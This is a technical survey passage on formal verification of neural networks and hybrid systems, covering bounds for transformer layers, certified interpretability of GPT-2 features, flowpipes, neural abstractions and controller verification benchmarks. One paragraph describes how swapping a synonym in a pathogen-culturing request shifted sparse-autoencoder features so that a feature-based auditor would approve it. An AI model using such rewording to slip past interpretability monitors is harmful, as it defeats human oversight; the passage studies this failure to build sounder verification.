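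Suppose softmax gives two tokens weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and both tokens have the value 10. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is always 10. Interval analysis treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 8 to 12. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes all the softmax outputs with a shared set of factors, as a zonotope does. When the verifier subtracts one output from another, it can then take into account that one tends to fall as the other rises.

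**Layer normalisation** subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With only two numbers, the smaller always becomes −1 and the larger 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Changing the input from (5.0, 5.1) to (5.1, 5.0) therefore changes each number by only 0.1 but each output by 2. For a list of *d* numbers, no output can exceed √(*d* − 1) in size before the network rescales it, so a verifier can always use that limit. The small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 768 numbers per token, which gives a limit of about 27.7, usually too wide to prove anything useful.

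Researchers often avoid this last problem by changing the network. Most of Liu, Zhang and Zhao's classifiers leave out the division. The competition's two vision transformers use batch normalisation instead, which scales by fixed numbers after training. The transformers have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many. Their proposers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

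### Recurrent models with contexts of any length

A verifier for a transformer has to handle every token, so its work grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models such as Mamba read one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. Each number in Mamba's state changes by the rule

*h* ← *ah* + *u*,

where *a* lies between 0 and 1, and both *a* and *u* depend on the current tokens. Suppose *a* is always 0.9 and *u* can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If *h* starts at 0, it stays between −1 and 1 however long the text is, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. That interval is an invariant, like those for program loops, and it is also the tightest one.

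*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that intervals lose no precision from one step to the next in models of this kind, once the verifier has bounded *a* and *u* at each step. The bounds on *a* and *u* may still be loose.

Other recurrent models rotate their state, which can make interval bounds useless. In one example, each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees and shrinks its length to about 85%. When a step is applied to a box, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.2 times as wide as the old one, so the computed box grows without limit while the true state stays small. Discs avoid this growth because a rotated disc is still a disc.

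For models like Mamba, the method can prove that an answer stays the same when any number of copies of a passage come before the document, even if each copy has different small changes. It can also cover every text made from a given set of tokens, but in the tests the results were informative mainly for a single repeated token.

These proofs cover whole models, but the models are small, and training them for such proofs can reduce accuracy. On one task, small minGRU models, a related type, kept over 80% accuracy with certificates for any number of copies. Mamba, trained with the same objective, fell below 78% in two of three runs.

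### What is proved of GPT-2's layers

Verifiers have proved more about parts of language models than about whole ones. One competition benchmark concerns sentences that ask whether a chatbot is human or that request medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a much smaller classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, takes these numbers as input. The verifier checks only the classifier. The proof covers a box around the numbers for some generated paraphrases, so it may not cover other paraphrases.

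**Replacement networks.** Researchers often study the internal workings of a language model through a substitute that is easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, and a transcoder reproduces the output of a layer's feedforward part. Both use a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels explain the language model only if the substitute computes nearly the same thing.

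*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request about culturing a pathogen. When a synonym replaced one word, the active features changed to features about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have approved the altered request.

Ladner and Althoff measure the mismatch by subtracting the substitute's output from the output of the layer it imitates and treating the result as one network. A verifier proves that no number in this difference exceeds a limit δ, and a search finds the smallest δ the verifier can prove. An adversarial attack looks for the largest difference that occurs, so the true worst case lies between the two results.

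For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved limit on the mismatch was typically below 1. That is not small, because altering the input changed the model's own numbers by similar amounts. The mismatch was larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders. Attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so loose bounds don't account for all of the increase.

Training the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the computed set of differences lowered the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features that they stay in the top 20 when the words change. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it predicted a different next token for 21% of the sentences in which one word was replaced with a synonym.

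All these proofs concern one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff run the model on altered sentences, collect the numbers that reach a given layer, and take the smallest convex set that contains them. They do this because current verifiers cannot carry a set of inputs through the whole model precisely enough. The proof covers every point in the convex set, but another permitted sentence could produce numbers outside it.

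*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an attention head gives the most weight to the same token under every small change to the embeddings. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can skip it and compare the scores directly. The method also keeps each query-key product as a polynomial, which is more precise than bounding it with planes.

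An earlier study had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that both appear to detect repeated words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences. Allowing changes of up to 0.0005 in each number, they could prove one head stable on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence.

The table gives the share of attention patterns that each method certified. The last column gives the share for which an attack failed to change the most attended token, so no sound method could certify a larger share.

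| Model and layer | Largest change | New method | CROWN | Intervals | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

The time per example rose from about 5 seconds in the first row to 45 minutes in the last. The changes, of 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so these results do not cover replacing a word.

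### From single layers to a whole language model

Ladner and Althoff propose joining their proofs about layers the way CoVeNN joins the parts of a network. Each block of the model would have a box of permitted inputs, and the verifier would prove that the outputs of one block lie inside the next block's box. If the first box contained every permitted version of the sentence, the proofs would cover the whole model. For now the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box makes its own block harder to verify and may require larger boxes in all the later blocks. Retraining some blocks to be more robust could help.

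Zhang, Huang and colleagues report results for the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. In 45 of 50 cases, their method certified that the most likely next token remains more likely than the 19 runners-up under changes of up to 0.002. It certified the same against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 of 50 cases.

These figures depend on an estimate. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear formula and adds a margin for the error. It sets the margin by measuring the error on sampled inputs and multiplying by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 450 combinations of an input and a size of change on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and no attack contradicted a certificate that the method had issued. This doesn't prove the certificates correct, because a sample can miss the worst error. A proved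 margin is available but much wider. On a small four-layer transformer, it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

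## Abstractions of systems that mix continuous motion and switching

Programs and feedforward networks run in separate steps, so a verifier can compute the effect of one instruction or layer at a time. A hybrid system also changes continuously between steps, and a proof has to cover those changes too.

### Hybrid automata

The usual model of such a system is a hybrid automaton. In Henzinger's definition, it consists of:

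- a finite list of real-valued **variables**, such as a temperature;
- a finite set of **modes**, such as off and on, and switches that lead from one mode to another;
- for each mode, a **flow**, which limits how fast the variables change, usually by a differential equation;
- for each mode, an **invariant**, which must hold for as long as the automaton stays in that mode;
- for each mode, a condition on the values with which the automaton may start there;
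- for each switch, a **guard**, which says when the automaton may take the switch, and a **reset**, which says what values the variables have afterwards.

An invariant in this sense is part of the model, unlike a loop invariant, which the verifier has to find and prove.

For the thermostat, with temperature *x*, the definition gives:

| Mode | Rate of change of *x* | Invariant | Guard for leaving the mode |
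|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −0.1*x* | *x* ≥ 18 | *x* < 19 |
| On | 5 − 0.1*x* | *x* ≤ 22 | *x* > 21 |

The guard allows the heater to turn on below 19 degrees, and the invariant forces it to turn on at 18. Switching the heater on or off doesn't immediately change the temperature, so both resets leave *x* unchanged.

In Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track, the variable is the train's distance to a gate, and a reset changes its value. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, the variable jumps from −100 to a number between 1,900 and 4,900, because the track is between 2,000 and 5,000 metres long. A sensor detects the train 1,000 metres before the gate, a controller reacts within *u* seconds, and the gate then takes 10 seconds to close. Henzinger asks which values of *u* ensure that the gate is closed whenever the train is within 10 metres of it. At its top speed of 50 metres per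 second, the train covers the first 990 metres after detection in 19.8 seconds, so *u* can be at most 9.8.

A hybrid automaton is a transition system in which each step either follows a flow for some length of time or takes an instantaneous switch. The earlier definitions of runs, safety and simulation therefore still apply. Liveness needs an extra condition, because infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time. For example, steps lasting 1, ½, ¼ seconds and so on add up to only 2 seconds. No real machine behaves like this, so a liveness claim covers only the runs in which time increases without limit. If a modelling mistake leaves no such runs, every liveness claim is vacuously true.

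### Which hybrid automata an algorithm can settle

No algorithm can decide reachability for every hybrid automaton. The proof uses machines with two counters that can grow without limit. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether one halts. A hybrid automaton can simulate one by storing each counter in a real-valued variable, for example by representing a counter value *n* as 1/2ⁿ.

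An algorithm exists for some restricted classes of hybrid systems. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) describes how restricting either the continuous motion or the switching can yield a finite abstraction that preserves the properties of interest.

**Timed automata** have the simplest motion, since every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. Guards compare clocks with whole numbers. If two clocks both read between 0 and 1 and the second is ahead, the second will reach 1 first whatever the exact readings, so all these states can share a block. In general, a block records the whole part of each clock's reading, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. For a reading above the largest number in the automaton, the block records only that it is above that number. The number of blocks is therefore finite,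 but it grows exponentially with the number of clocks. The abstraction is bisimilar to the automaton if the property ignores exact durations.

Rajeev Alur and David Dill published this result in 1990. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), researchers extended it to several other classes by translating them into timed automata or by a similar argument.

**Initialised rectangular automata** let each variable's rate of change vary within a range. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) give the example of a water level that falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. "Initialised" means that whenever a switch changes a variable's range of rates, it also resets that variable. Their algorithm replaces each variable with two, which track its lowest and highest possible values. Both move at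 constant rates, and the result can be translated into a timed automaton.

Some of these automata have no finite bisimulation, even with only two variables. But a finite machine can describe every sequence of switches they allow, which is enough to decide whether a mode is reachable.

Both restrictions are strict. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability becomes undecidable if a timed automaton gains a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its reading. The water tank is not initialised either, because turning a valve does not make the level jump. Most physical quantities behave the same way.

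*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata, even without the reset condition, provided no rate is negative. If variables can both rise and fall, as the water level does, the problem is undecidable even with the time limit.

**O-minimal systems** can have much more complex motion, but every switch must reset the variables independently of their earlier values. The sets and flows must also be definable in an o-minimal theory, a logical language in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. This excludes sets such as the zeros of the sine function. Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry proved in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (2000) that these systems always have a finite bisimulation. To use the bisimulation in an algorithm, the verifier must also be able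 to compute its blocks.

The thermostat belongs to none of these classes, because the temperature's rate of change depends on the temperature itself and switching modes does not reset any variable. For most such systems, verifiers give up completeness and compute an over-approximation.

### Hybridisation

Hybridisation divides the state space into cells and replaces the flow in each cell with a simpler one that allows every motion the original allows. The simpler flow can be just a range of rates for each variable, and Henzinger notes that the approximation can be as accurate as desired if the cells are small enough.

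An abstraction with a single cell can bound the time the thermostat takes to heat a room from 18 to 22 degrees. The heating rate, 5 − 0.1*x*, falls from 3.2 at 18 degrees to 2.8 at 22, and the abstraction allows any rate in this range. The temperature has to rise by 4 degrees, so heating in the abstraction takes between 4/3.2 = 1.25 and 4/2.8 ≈ 1.43 units of time. The actual rate always stays in the permitted range, so the abstraction includes every real heating curve, and the real time must lie between these limits.

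Splitting the range at 20 degrees gives rates of 3.0 to 3.2 in the lower cell and 2.8 to 3.0 in the upper one. The shortest time is now 2/3.2 + 2/3.0 ≈ 1.29 and the longest is 2/3.0 + 2/2.8 ≈ 1.38.

| Cells | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Exact solution | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Solving the differential equation gives the exact value, 10 ln(32/28). Two cells are enough to prove the rule that heating takes at most 1.4 units, while one cell leaves the answer unknown. The bounds on the rate also remove a spurious behaviour of the five-band abstraction in the first section, where the temperature could stay in one band forever.

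With one variable, doubling the number of cells halves the uncertainty, which is manageable. Dividing the range of each of six variables into ten gives a million cells. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) notes that the tools for analysing the resulting automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes. Giving each cell a linear differential equation and an error margin can reduce the number of cells needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

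### Flowpipes

Once the flows are simple enough, a verifier has to compute the reachable set. Most tools do this by building a flowpipe, a sequence of sets that together contain every trajectory from the starting set. Each set covers all of one short time step, so the check also includes the states between steps.

Suppose the thermostat's heater has just come on at 18 degrees and the time step is 0.25. The tool starts with a candidate range of 18 to 19 for the temperature during the step. In that range the rate is between 3.1 and 3.2, so the temperature rises by at most 0.8 and never reaches 19. This confirms the candidate range, since a trajectory would have to reach 19 before leaving it. The first segment of the flowpipe is therefore [18, 18.8]. At the end of the step the temperature is between 18.775 and 18.8, and the next segment starts from that interval.

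When the flowpipe meets a guard, the tool applies the reset and starts a new flowpipe in the next mode. Different trajectories meet the guard at different times, so several segments of the flowpipe may overlap it. Following each overlap separately multiplies the number of flowpipes, but merging the overlaps into one starting set can add states that the system never reaches. Merging adds no such states for the thermostat, because the heater can switch off at any temperature between 21 and 22 degrees and a single interval represents that range exactly.

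A flowpipe normally covers only a limited period. The proof extends to all time if each new set eventually lies inside the sets already computed, as happens with the thermostat after one cycle of heating and cooling.

Upright boxes work badly for a system that rotates every point around the origin at a constant speed, as they do for the recurrent models that rotate their state. If the starting set is an upright square and a new upright box encloses the rotated one after each eighth of a turn, each box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the square, although the real set is back where it started. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. Shorter time steps make it worse, although they usually make a flowpipe more accurate. As the steps shrink, the growth factor over a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

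Zonotopes avoid the problem in this example because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. But disturbances and nonlinear motion add directions to the zonotope at each step, and a tool that merges directions to save memory brings back some of the wrapping. The tool Flow\* uses Taylor models instead. Each one describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval, so it keeps track of how the variables depend on one another.

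Nonlinear systems remain hard. When Abate and colleagues wrote, the largest nonlinear model in the field's annual competition had seven variables.

### Models that stay close

The abstractions so far contain every trajectory of the system. Another approach is to use a model whose trajectories may all differ from the real ones, and to prove that the difference stays small. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed this idea for discrete and continuous systems alike. Two models are approximately bisimilar with precision *e* if their states can be matched so that:

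- the observed values of matched states differ by at most *e*;
- whenever either of two matched states can take a step, the other can take a corresponding step, and the resulting states match again;
- every starting state of either model matches a starting state of the other.

With *e* = 0, this is exact bisimulation.

To prove safety, the verifier enlarges the unsafe set by adding every point within *e* of it. If the abstraction never enters the enlarged set, the system never enters the original one, because any unsafe state of the system would have a matching abstract state within *e* of it. The verifier can also prove a violation if the abstraction reaches a point more than *e* inside the unsafe set, because the system then has a run that enters the unsafe set too. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

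Errors add up when an engineer simplifies a model in stages. If one model is within 0.1 of the system and a second is within 0.2 of the first, the second is within 0.3 of the system.

Suppose that a system starts anywhere between −2 and 2 and changes at each step by the rule

*x* ← 0.5*x* + *u*,

where the input *u* is −1, 0 or 1. The abstraction uses the same rule and input, but rounds each result to the nearest multiple of 0.1. It has only 41 states, from −2.0 to 2.0. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05, and the rule halves any error already present. If the two models differ by at most 0.1 before a step, they differ afterwards by at most

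0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1.

The error therefore never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs.

This abstraction proves that *x* never exceeds 2.15, because its states never exceed 2.05. It is also true that *x* never exceeds 2.05, but the abstraction cannot prove this because its state 2.0 is within 0.1 of the unsafe set. A grid with spacing 0.02 keeps the error within 0.02 and proves the tighter limit with 201 states.

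The argument works because the rule brings nearby states closer together. If it multiplied *x* by 0.9 instead, the error bound for the same grid would rise to 0.5. If it left *x* unchanged apart from the input, the rounding errors could add up without limit. If it doubled *x*, they would grow exponentially.

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that a grid of this kind exists for any precision whenever trajectories under the same input converge. They also showed why some such condition is needed. In their example, the rate of change of *x* equals *x*, so any two trajectories move apart exponentially. The states of a grid can be listed one after another, but the real numbers cannot, so some abstract state has to match two different starting values. The trajectories from those values eventually lie more than 2*e*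 apart, and no abstract state can then be within *e* of both.

Pola and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum with friction. Their model represents the pendulum's angle and speed to a precision of 0.25 with a grid of 25 states, but it needs about 20,000 possible values for the motor's torque. They searched it for a sequence of torques that makes the pendulum alternate between two patterns of swinging, and solutions of the real equations then follow the same sequence to within 0.25. The guarantee holds only at the model's steps, which are two seconds apart. Proving safety between steps would require a flowpipe or a further margin.

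Because the match works in both directions, we can also learn something about the system from failing to find a controller for the abstraction. With a one-sided approximate simulation, we could not infer from that failure whether the system has a controller.

### Neural abstractions

Hybridisation needs cells that are small where the flow bends sharply, and can use larger ones elsewhere. Abate and colleagues let a neural network find them. They train a ReLU network *N* to approximate the system's rate of change, *f*, and then prove that the error is at most ε everywhere in the region of interest. The abstraction changes at the rate

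*N*(*x*) + *d*,

where the disturbance *d* can be anything of size at most ε. It allows every trajectory of the system, because the real difference *f*(*x*) − *N*(*x*) is always one of the permitted disturbances. The network here is part of the verifier's model, whereas in a neural network control system it is part of the machine.

The method trains the network on sample points, and then a solver looks for a point where the error exceeds the bound. If the solver finds one, the method adds that point and others near it to the samples, trains the network further and checks again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the abstraction is ready.

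A ReLU network is linear within each on/off pattern, so the abstraction is a hybrid automaton with one mode for each pattern that occurs. SpaceEx, a tool specialised for linear flows, can then compute the automaton's flowpipe. Abate and colleagues compared this approach with running Flow\* directly on the original equations.

| Model | Flow\* | Neural abstraction | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 215 s | 8 |
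| Steam governor | proved, 62 s | proved, 219 s | 29 |
| Exponential | error grew too large, 1,034 s | proved, 308 s | 12 |
| Water tank | not applicable | proved, 49 s | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | not applicable | proved, 19 s | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | not applicable | proved, 59 s | 32 |

Flow\* was much faster on the first two models. The neural method is most useful for the last three, whose equations contain roots. In the water tank, for instance, the level *x* changes at the rate 1.5 − √*x*, and the slope of √*x* is infinite at zero. Flow\* cannot handle this because it relies on derivatives, but the neural method only has to bound the error in the rate itself.

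The kind of abstraction depends on the network's activation function. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds: a constant rate in each cell, a linear rate in each cell, and a single smooth formula for the whole region. The table gives averages over repeated runs. The error is the sum of the bounds for all the variables, and each flowpipe covers one second.

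| Model | Rate | Error | Modes | Flowpipe | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, 1 variable | constant | 0.22 | 5 | 0.01 s | 7 s |
| | linear | 0.09 | 7 | 0.08 s | 70 s |
| | smooth | 0.07 | 1 | 4.4 s | 18 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2, 2 variables | constant | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| | linear | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86 s |
| | smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s | 232 s |
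| | linear | 0.80 | 8 | 0.13 s | 21 s |
| | smooth | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s | 133 s |

The smooth formula is the most precise, but its flowpipes take the longest to compute. Constant rates are the easiest to analyse in principle, but they gave the fastest flowpipe only for the smallest of these three models, because a loose error bound makes the reachable set grow quickly. For the tank with four variables, the error bounds add up to 2.57 although no variable changes faster than 1, so a constant-rate abstraction gives little information about the motion until the tool computes a tighter bound for each mode. Linear rates were the best compromise for this tank.

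Model size is the main limitation. The largest model Edwards and colleagues tried had six variables. It took seven minutes on average, and three attempts ran past the 30-minute limit. Proving the error bound took most of that time.

### Random disturbances

In all these abstractions, a disturbance can take any value within its limits. If an engineer knows how likely each value is, a stochastic abstraction can use that information. It divides the states into cells and gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of stepping from one cell to another, because that probability depends on where in the first cell the system starts.

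Suppose all the safe states form one cell, and the chance of leaving it in one step is between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on the state. The chance of staying safe for 100 steps is then between 0.998¹⁰⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 82% and 90%.

These bounds are proved, unlike an estimate from simulated runs. The gap between them comes from the abstraction, and smaller cells can narrow it. The system itself has a risk of at least 9.5%, which no refinement can remove. The bounds depend on the assumed probabilities of the disturbances and on the number of steps. If the system has at least a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe cell at every step, it eventually leaves with probability 1.

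## Neural networks that control physical systems

In a neural network control system, a neural network steers a physical system, which engineers call the plant. In a drone, for example, the network might read the position, speed and tilt every 0.1 seconds and set the thrust and torques. The thrust and torques stay constant until the next reading, while the plant moves according to its differential equations. The new state goes back into the network, so an error in one decision affects all the later ones.

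The control loop is a hybrid system in which a clock triggers a jump at each reading. A verifier can compute a flowpipe from one reading to the next, then bound the network's output to find the possible control inputs for the next interval.

A proof about the network alone does not show that the system it controls is safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run. For example, the ACAS Xu proofs in the first section concern single decisions and do not show that the two aircraft will avoid a collision.

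### Why separate bounds fail

Suppose that the state *x* starts between −1 and 1 and changes at each step by the rule

*x* ← *x* + *u*, where *u* = −0.5*x*.

Each step halves *x*, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero.

A verifier that bounds the plant and the controller separately finds that *x* is in [−1, 1] and *u* is in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both ranges are exact, but adding them gives [−1.5, 1.5], which allows for *x* = 1 with *u* = 0.5, although the controller sets *u* to −0.5 when *x* is 1. This error multiplies the bound by 1.5 at every step. After ten steps the bound is about 57.7, and the system appears to diverge when it actually converges.

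A neural controller does not come as a simple formula like −0.5*x*, so the verifier has to approximate it. Suppose a network computes the same input with two ReLU neurons:

*u* = 0.5·ReLU(−*x*) − 0.5·ReLU(*x*).

If the verifier encloses each neuron between two parallel lines, as zonotopes do, it gets

−0.5*x* − 0.25 ≤ *u* ≤ −0.5*x* + 0.25.

This gives a wider range for *u* than before, from −0.75 to 0.75, but it keeps the term −0.5*x*, which partly cancels the *x* in the plant's rule. The next state is within 0.25 of 0.5*x*, so it lies in [−0.75, 0.75], and the bound shrinks by a quarter at every step.

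| How the verifier treats *u* | Bound after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of *x* | 1.5 | 2.25 | 57.7 |
| Between two parallel lines in *x* | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| Exactly −0.5*x* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

### How the tools keep the dependence

**CROWN-Reach**, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, extends α,β-CROWN to control systems. It uses Flow\* to represent the plant's state as a Taylor model. CROWN then bounds the network's output with linear formulas in the state, and the tool combines these formulas with the Taylor model.

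The combination is simplest if the upper and lower formulas have the same slope, as in the example above. The network's output is then a linear formula plus an interval, which is a Taylor model. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses this shared-slope rule in a similar method. It also explains why one should not simply pass the Taylor model forward through the network. A linear Taylor model loses precision at each layer because each approximation ignores the later layers, and polynomials of higher degree require too much computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it takes the later layers into account.

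**CORA**, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the factors that scale its directions. If *x* = ε₁ and the plant computes *x*², a polynomial zonotope represents the square exactly as ε₁², while an ordinary zonotope needs a new factor ε₂ and represents it as ½ + ½ε₂, which loses the connection that *x*² is 0 when *x* is 0. The state and the network's output also share factors, so terms can cancel when the plant combines them.

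**JuliaReach** represents the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. **immrax**, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, builds a larger system in which each state describes a set of states of the original system. A single trajectory of the larger system bounds every trajectory of the original.

When the result is still too loose, the tools divide the starting set and analyse each part separately. Each variable they divide multiplies the number of parts.

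### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural network control systems. Four tools took part in this category, which had 12 benchmarks. The organisers ran all the tools on the same server but did not rank them.

The networks had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they were much smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse without a plant. Verification is difficult here because the network and plant interact repeatedly. The table shows some of the results for three of the tools.

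| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | violated, 5.6 s | violated, 1.2 s | violated, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
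| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The controller must bring the drone to a given height and keep it there, making 50 decisions over five seconds. CORA proved that it does so in 33 seconds of computation. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour because it had to divide the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range of each of six variables was a hundredth as wide.

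On the double pendulum benchmark with looser limits, CORA could not decide whether the controller stayed within them, but the other two tools could. The two double pendulum benchmarks use different controllers. The competition called the controller that broke its limits "more robust", but its limits were also stricter.

The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training a controller for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The standard controller was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, so that small uncertainties in the state would have less effect. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller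 and 25 for the robust one. As with image classifiers, changing the training can help verification more than changing the verifier.

VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu, shows what a proof about the whole loop adds. Every second, the system uses its previous advisory to select one of nine networks, which advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. In the benchmark, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending at one of four speeds. It has to stay more than 100 feet from the other aircraft vertically for ten seconds.

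Most advisories allow several accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the aircraft is safe at the two slower descents but comes too close at the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest, only the slowest descent is safe. Each rule fixes the pilot's choices in advance, so these proofs do not cover a pilot who responds differently from one advisory to the next.

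immrax reported results for only six cases, but it was often very fast, taking 0.12 seconds for the cruise control. It assumes that the network updates its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It therefore analyses a different system, and on a single pendulum its verdict is the opposite of the other tools'.

### Benchmarks that remain difficult

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay under a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying the benchmark to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. But CORA's developers report that the reachable set they computed itself grew uncontrollably, while simulated runs appeared stable.

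The starting set also leaves little room for error. The highest starting speed is about 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting point is about 0.403, so a small overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach completed the proof when the largest starting speed in each direction was halved, which lowers the highest speed to about 0.198.

In another benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. The network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and small overestimates can build up with each decision. CORA proved the property only after reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width. The smaller set has about 2.6% of the original volume.

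The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware, so its results are easy to compare with those from 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) covers the same four tools and NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software, and its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. CORA took 30 seconds on the quadrotor in 2025, slightly less than in 2026.

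Progress was also slow the year before, when the returning tools proved only one more case than in 2024. One reason is that few cases remain open. In both years, CORA settled 21 of the 23 cases for which it reported a result, including the balancing task with its smaller starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that larger networks and more complex plants would encourage further progress.

### Policy predicate abstraction

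Some controllers choose from a list of actions in a setting described by whole numbers, such as a sliding-tile puzzle or a package-delivery problem. Flowpipes don't apply because nothing moves continuously, but there can still be too many states to search. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapts predicate abstraction to such systems. The method is called policy predicate abstraction, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects an action in each state.

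Ordinary predicate abstraction allows a step from one block to another if some state in the first has an action that leads into the second, so it includes everything any controller could do. Policy predicate abstraction also requires the network to select that action in that state. Checking one abstract step requires only one copy of the network in the solver's formula, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of the run, which quickly takes too much computation.

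The 2022 method requires the network's weights, a formal model of the environment and, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes, predicates chosen by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates with counterexample-guided refinement. This required handling a new cause of spurious counterexamples.

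Suppose an abstraction groups a robot's positions 0 to 9 into one block. The network moves the robot left from position 7 but right from position 2. Because of position 7, the abstraction allows a step left out of the block. If the real robot can enter the block only at position 2, a path that then continues left is spurious, because the network would move the robot right from there, even though the robot could physically move left.

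The ideal remedy is a predicate that describes exactly where the network's choice changes. Such a predicate is hard to find, so the method separates the two known states with a simple limit, such as "the position is less than 7". If the choice changes at position 5 instead, the verifier may need further rounds. Vinzent and colleagues also tried separating position 2 from every other position. This was quicker on some easier problems but solved three fewer problems in total.

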